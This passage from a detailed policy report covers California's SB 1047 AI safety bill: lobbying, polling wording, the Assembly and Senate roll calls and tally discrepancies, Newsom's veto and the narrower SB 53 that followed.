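Supporters also wrote to Newsom. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely, wrote to him and the legislative leaders on August 23. *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) said that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticize it or risk losing millions of dollars in equity. This gave Saunders and Kokotajlo a direct interest in the bill's whistleblower protections, but their account is also first-hand evidence of why such protections might be needed. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also sent Newsom letters of support. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed the bill on August 26 according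 to KQED, or August 27 according to Ghaffary, and described the decision as "a tough call."

### Congress or California

Most people in the dispute agreed that a federal law would be better than a state one. Wiener said on August 26 that he probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted, and Anthropic and the four professors also preferred federal rules in principle. They disagreed with the bill's opponents about whether Congress would act in time and what California should do until it did.

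Lofgren and Eshoo made the most careful case for waiting. They had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal interference, but they thought AI was different because a model published in another state would reach California over the internet anyway, and only the federal government could negotiate with other countries. Wiener's bill partly answers the first point, since it applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. But that reach also strengthens their broader argument, because one state would have been setting rules for most of the country's leading AI companies.

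Wiener often said that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation since the days of floppy disks. Lofgren and Eshoo could cite fifteen committee hearings since 2019 and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which they had helped write and which led to NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. OpenAI listed three bills it supported in Congress: one to give congressional backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, one to widen access to research computing, and one to promote AI education. As OpenAI described them, none required developers to test a model before releasing it, so Saunders and Kokotajlo were right that these bills were no substitute for SB 1047.

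Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, added that Congress could override California at any time by passing its own law. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi told the House members who disliked state action to write that law themselves. Congress's power to override made it less risky for California to go first, though companies would have had to pay for compliance in the meantime.

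Later events support Wiener's forecast. After the veto, Lofgren said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance." In MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the members who had sought the veto to enact the parts of SB 1047 they had praised. Instead, by May 2025 the House was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. More than 30 California legislators from both parties objected, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). In March 2026, a CalMatters analysis in Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) still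 described federal legislation as gridlocked.

### Whether companies would leave

Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or decline to release their models in California, and OpenAI quoted her two weeks later. Wiener had already given the Assembly Judiciary Committee a good answer about relocation, which was that moving would not free a company from the law. He also recalled that the industry had wrongly predicted an exodus over the state's 2018 privacy law. That is a reasonable precedent, although the privacy law did not make companies liable for catastrophes.

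He had less to say about companies withholding models. Lofgren cited Meta, which had just decided not to release an advanced model in Europe because of the rules there. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that OpenAI had made similar warnings about the European Union's AI Act, but the departures had not followed. The two cases suggest that a large company may hold back a product but is unlikely to abandon a rich market. The risk of a model being withheld was probably greatest for open models, because a developer that gives its model away earns little directly from Californians who download it and cannot easily keep the model out of one state.

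OpenAI also predicted that engineers would leave California, but gave no evidence. Because of the veto, the prediction was never tested.

### What the polls measured

Both sides could cite a poll in their favor. For the sponsors, the Center for AI Safety hired David Binder Research to run a poll, and the Economic Security Project hired YouGov. CalChamber and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, each ran a poll as well.

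| Sponsor | Description of the bill in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, late August | Developers must run safety tests and are liable for catastrophes if they failed to take appropriate precautions | About 70% support |
| Center for AI Safety | Companies must test the most powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" against harms such as biological weapons | 77% support |
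| CalChamber | A new state agency decides how companies develop models, and small start-ups may owe tens of millions of dollars in fines | 28% support, 46% oppose, 26% neutral |
| Economic Security Project, after passage | Almost the same as the Center for AI Safety's, with a note that the bill could have national effects | 78% support |

The 49-point gap between the Center for AI Safety's poll result and CalChamber's almost certainly comes from the wording. CalChamber's question mentioned "orders from state bureaucrats" and companies leaving the state, but didn't indicate that the bill concerned catastrophes. It was also misleading about start-ups, since the bill's cost thresholds would have exempted nearly all of them. The Center for AI Safety's question mentioned blackouts and biological weapons but left out the costs and every argument against the bill, and few people would oppose "reasonable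 safeguards" described that way.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute used the plainest wording, although it too left out the opponents' case. Its polls put support at about 59 percent in July and 65 percent in early August, before the 70 percent in the table. Gandhi told the House Democrats that 77 percent of likely California voters supported SB 1047. It would have been more accurate to say that they liked the idea of safety tests, because a respondent could agree with the sponsors' question and still object to the bill's liability rules or audits. YouGov surveyed registered voters nationwide after the Legislature had passed the bill, so its poll could not have influenced the floor votes.

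### Lobbyists and money

Ghaffary reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill. State filings don't show how much they spent on it, because companies that employ lobbyists report a total for each quarter and, as CalMatters (2024) confirmed, don't have to break it down by bill. A sample form in the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019) lists three bills beside a single payment of $9,000.

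Google reported spending more than $10.7 million on lobbying from July through September, the largest quarterly total in a decade. SB 1047 was among the bills it opposed, but its reported spending on that bill was probably far lower. CalMatters (2024) traced $9.75 million of the total to two associations that advertised against bills requiring technology companies to help pay for journalism. The remaining $1 million or so covered all of Google's other lobbying, including on other bills and at several state agencies. Wiener said Google's effort against his bill was "not a tidal wave" and took place mostly online.

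Other AI companies reported much less. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring of 2024, according to KQED, and spent nearly $140,000 on state lobbying that year. CalMatters (2025) calculated that all organizations together spent about $540 million. Anthropic first reported lobbying expenses in California in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz spent $300,000 that year, its own record, so it must have spent less in 2024.

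The large sums came after the Legislature had voted on SB 1047. On September 13, 2024, Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. In 2025 Meta spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying in California and put $20 million into a committee to support candidates who favor fewer AI regulations.

The letters, polls and lobbying may still have changed some votes in August. In their reports on the Assembly vote, LAist and Ghaffary named many of the bill's supporters and opponents, but neither quoted a legislator who cited this pressure as a reason for their vote.

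## The floor votes of August 28 and 29

The Assembly took up SB 1047 on August 28, three days before the legislative session ended. Senators do not present their own bills on the Assembly floor, so Assemblymember Steve Bennett, a Democrat, presented it for Wiener. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the official record, places the debate and vote between 3:33 and 3:48 p.m. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16.

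### The Assembly roll call

| Party | Ayes | Noes | Present that day but not voting | On sick leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 48 | 16 | 13 | 2 |

The totals add up to 79 because one of the 80 seats was vacant. The seven Democrats who voted no were Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. The two Republicans who voted aye were Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. The nine Republicans who voted no were Juan Alanis, Laurie Davies, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover, Jim Patterson, Joe Patterson, Kate Sanchez, Tri Ta and Greg Wallis.

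Seven Democratic noes was an unusually high number. The Assembly had already voted on more than fifty bills that day, and none had drawn more than three Democratic noes or passed with fewer than 54 ayes, so SB 1047 had the weakest support of any bill up to that point. Opposition usually came from Republicans. For example, a bill on election petitions passed 55–17, with every Republican and no Democrat voting against it.

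Most of the members who voted against SB 1047 supported some regulation of AI. Less than an hour earlier, the Assembly had voted 73–0 to pass SB 942, Senator Josh Becker's bill on labeling and detecting AI-generated content. Six of the seven Democrats and eight of the nine Republicans who opposed SB 1047 had voted for SB 942. Unlike Becker's bill, Wiener's could have made a developer liable for a catastrophe.

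Irwin was the only member known to have voted for SB 1047 in committee and against it on the floor. She voted aye in the privacy committee in June despite her doubts about whether the state could hire enough experts, so those doubts may not explain her no vote in August. That same afternoon she presented another bill on the subject, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 892, on standards for automated decision systems that the state buys. It passed 75–0.

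Of the other seven Democrats on the privacy committee who had supported the bill in June, six voted for it again: Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, Isaac Bryan, Josh Lowenthal, Chris Ward, Buffy Wicks and Lori Wilson. The seventh, Liz Ortega, was on sick leave. The committee's three Republicans, Dixon, Hoover and Joe Patterson, had not voted in June and now voted no.

### The fifteen who did not vote

Two of the fifteen members who did not vote, Ortega and Sabrina Cervantes, were absent all day on leave for illness. The other thirteen were at the Capitol. The Democrats among them were Tasha Boerner, Wendy Carrillo, Corey Jackson, Stephanie Nguyen, Sharon Quirk-Silva, Freddie Rodriguez and Carlos Villapudua. The Republicans were Phillip Chen, Megan Dahle, Bill Essayli, Heath Flora, James Gallagher and Tom Lackey.

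All thirteen are recorded as voting for the bills immediately before and after SB 1047, both of which passed 77–0. Assembly members can add their votes later in the day, so the thirteen may not have been in the room for either vote. But any member who added a vote to those bills later could have added one to SB 1047 as well. Most of the thirteen therefore probably chose not to take a position, although an oversight is possible in any one case.

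Nguyen was presiding over the Assembly when it took up the bill, but that does not explain why she did not vote on it, since she voted on several other bills while presiding that afternoon.

Not voting could be useful to a Democrat who disliked the bill but did not want to go on record against Wiener, or to a Republican who saw some merit in it. The roll call does not show whether either motive applied to a particular member.

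### Why the published tallies differ

Most news reports gave the result as 41–9. Ghaffary and LAist used that figure on the day of the vote, and the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) used it the next day. The count was almost certainly 41–9 when the presiding officer announced the result.

Assembly members can add a vote after the result is announced, until the end of that day's session, as long as it does not change the outcome. Seven more ayes and seven more noes turn 41–9 into the official 48–16. Members can also change their votes, but only if nobody objects, and the Assembly's journal lists those changes under the bill. Irwin, for instance, changed her vote from aye to no on an education bill that afternoon. The journal lists no changes for SB 1047, so the fourteen extra votes appear to have come from members who had not voted when the roll closed.

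Two other reported totals are harder to explain. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, reported a vote of 49–15, while the official count was 48–16. The office's figure could be an earlier count only if a member later switched from aye to no, and the journal shows no switch, so the press release is most likely wrong. CalMatters reported 48–15 the next morning, which could be a mistake or the count before the last member added a no.

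The 41 votes in favor were the minimum needed for passage. If one of those members had held back, the bill would probably still have passed soon afterward. Bennett could have moved a call to keep the vote open, as Wicks had done earlier that afternoon for SB 450, a housing bill that passed 54–8 after 35 minutes. Bennett did not need a call for SB 1047, and seven more members later added their votes in favor.

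Those seven additional ayes show support, but they are weaker evidence of commitment than the first 41, because the bill had already passed and they could not change the outcome. The seven late noes could not change it either. The official roll call does not separate early votes from late ones, so it does not show which members cast the 41 ayes that passed the bill.

### The Senate's concurrence

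The bill returned to the Senate the next morning, August 29, for a vote on the Assembly's amendments. Wiener presented it in a few sentences, and no other senator spoke. According to the transcript published by CalMatters, he said the amendments had "significantly narrowed requirements imposed on developers." He mentioned the changes to civil penalties and court orders, the removal of certain criminal penalties, and the use of an existing agency instead of a new one.

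Wiener's summary was accurate about enforcement but somewhat generous about the requirements, most of which had survived. It was a sensible way to present the bill to senators who had supported a version that was stricter in some respects three months earlier.

Senator Steven Bradford, who was presiding, announced 29 ayes and 9 noes, and Senator Scott Wiener's office repeated that figure in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The official total in FastDemocracy's bill history is 30–9, so one more aye probably entered the record after the announcement. Dave Min, a Democrat, was the only senator who did not vote. He had been there earlier that morning, when all forty senators voted on another of Wiener's bills, SB 960, but the record does not show whether he had since left the chamber or was withholding his vote.

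In May the Senate had passed the bill 32–1, with seven senators not voting. The number of ayes therefore fell by only two, while the number of noes rose by eight. Three senators stand out in the August vote:

- Josh Becker, a Democrat, voted no. He had voted for the bill in the Appropriations Committee in May.
- Scott Wilk, a Republican, voted aye.
- Marie Alvarado-Gil had been a Democrat in May but joined the Republicans in early August, which left the Senate with 31 Democrats and nine Republicans.

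Becker voted against the bill, Wilk voted for it and Min did not vote. The official total is consistent with the other 29 Democrats voting aye and the other eight Republicans, including Alvarado-Gil, voting no.

The May and August floor votes can be reconciled if Ben Allen was the only Democrat who missed the May vote, as seems likely, and Wilk was the only Republican who voted aye. The 32 ayes in May would then have been 31 Democrats and Wilk. By August the bill had lost the votes of Becker, Alvarado-Gil and Min and gained Allen's, leaving 30 ayes. The eight new noes would be Becker, Alvarado-Gil and six Republicans who had not voted in May.

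On this reading, the bill lost little of its Senate support between May and August. Mostly, Republicans who had previously avoided taking a position now opposed it. Many other bills that morning also divided the Senate along party lines, including two of Wiener's. SB 960, on street design, passed 31–9, and SB 957, on collecting health data about sexual orientation and gender identity, passed 30–9. SB 1047 had drawn only one no vote in May, which was unusual, but by late August its total resembled that of an ordinary Democratic bill.

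Becker's vote is the exception because he was a Democrat with a strong interest in AI legislation. A few minutes before the vote on SB 1047, the Senate had, at his request, accepted the Assembly's amendments to his own AI bill, SB 942, by 34–2. He did not speak during the SB 1047 vote, so he gave no reason on the floor for opposing a bill he had supported in committee.

Support for the bill came overwhelmingly from Democrats in both houses. Two of 17 Assembly Republicans and one of nine Senate Republicans also voted for it, so Wiener's office was literally correct when it called the vote in each house bipartisan.

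### The override arithmetic and the veto

The Legislature can override a governor's veto with the votes of two thirds of all members in each house, which is 54 in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate.

| House | Final vote for SB 1047 | Needed to override | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 48 | 54 | 6 short |
| Senate | 30 | 27 | 3 over |

An override was possible on paper in the Assembly without anyone changing a no vote. Nine Democrats had not voted, including Ortega and Cervantes, who were on sick leave. If those two had returned and voted aye, supporters would have needed only four of the other seven.

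A veto override was very unlikely in practice. Legislators who voted for SB 1047 in August were supporting a colleague's bill and did not yet know what Newsom would do. An override would have required them to defeat a governor whose party held large majorities in both houses and who would decide on their other bills for two more years. California lawmakers had not overridden a veto since about 1980. The Legislature had also finished its regular business for the year on August 31, which made an override even harder.

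The bill went to Newsom on September 9, and he vetoed it on September 29, a day before his deadline. In his veto message he argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. Industry groups had similarly complained in the spring that size was a poor measure of danger.

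Wiener had few good options for meeting that objection. Restoring the performance comparison he had removed in June would have answered part of Newsom's criticism but also revived opposition from start-ups and open-source developers.

The bill returned to the Senate after the veto, and the last entry in its history is "Consideration of Governor's veto pending." The Senate never voted on an override, and the bill died when the two-year session ended in November.

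### SB 53, the narrower successor

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also announced a working group on frontier models. Wiener used parts of the group's report in his next bill, SB 53. After amending the bill on the Assembly floor, he brought it back to the Assembly privacy committee on September 11, 2025. The committee passed it 12–1, according to CalMatters, compared with 8–0 for SB 1047 the year before.

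SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 training operations, its whistleblower protections and CalCompute, but required much less of developers. It mainly required disclosure. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish detailed safety information, and smaller developers of frontier models would publish only the basics. Companies would also confidentially send the state's Office of Emergency Services their risk assessments of models they used internally but had not released. The bill dropped SB 1047's mandatory audits and the duty to hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

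The penalty under SB 53 was $1 million per violation, much less than the largest fines under SB 1047, which rose with a model's development cost. But SB 53 was tougher in one respect than the version of SB 1047 that Newsom had vetoed, because the state could fine a company even if no harm or imminent danger had followed, for example for failing to publish or follow its safety framework.

The opposition was also milder. A lobbyist for Anthropic told the committee that the company supported SB 53, firmer backing than it had given SB 1047. CalChamber, TechNet and other trade groups still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, but they thanked him for his changes. Dixon, by then the committee's vice chair, asked why the large platforms had not taken a position, and Wiener said he could not speak for them. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed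 SB 1047.
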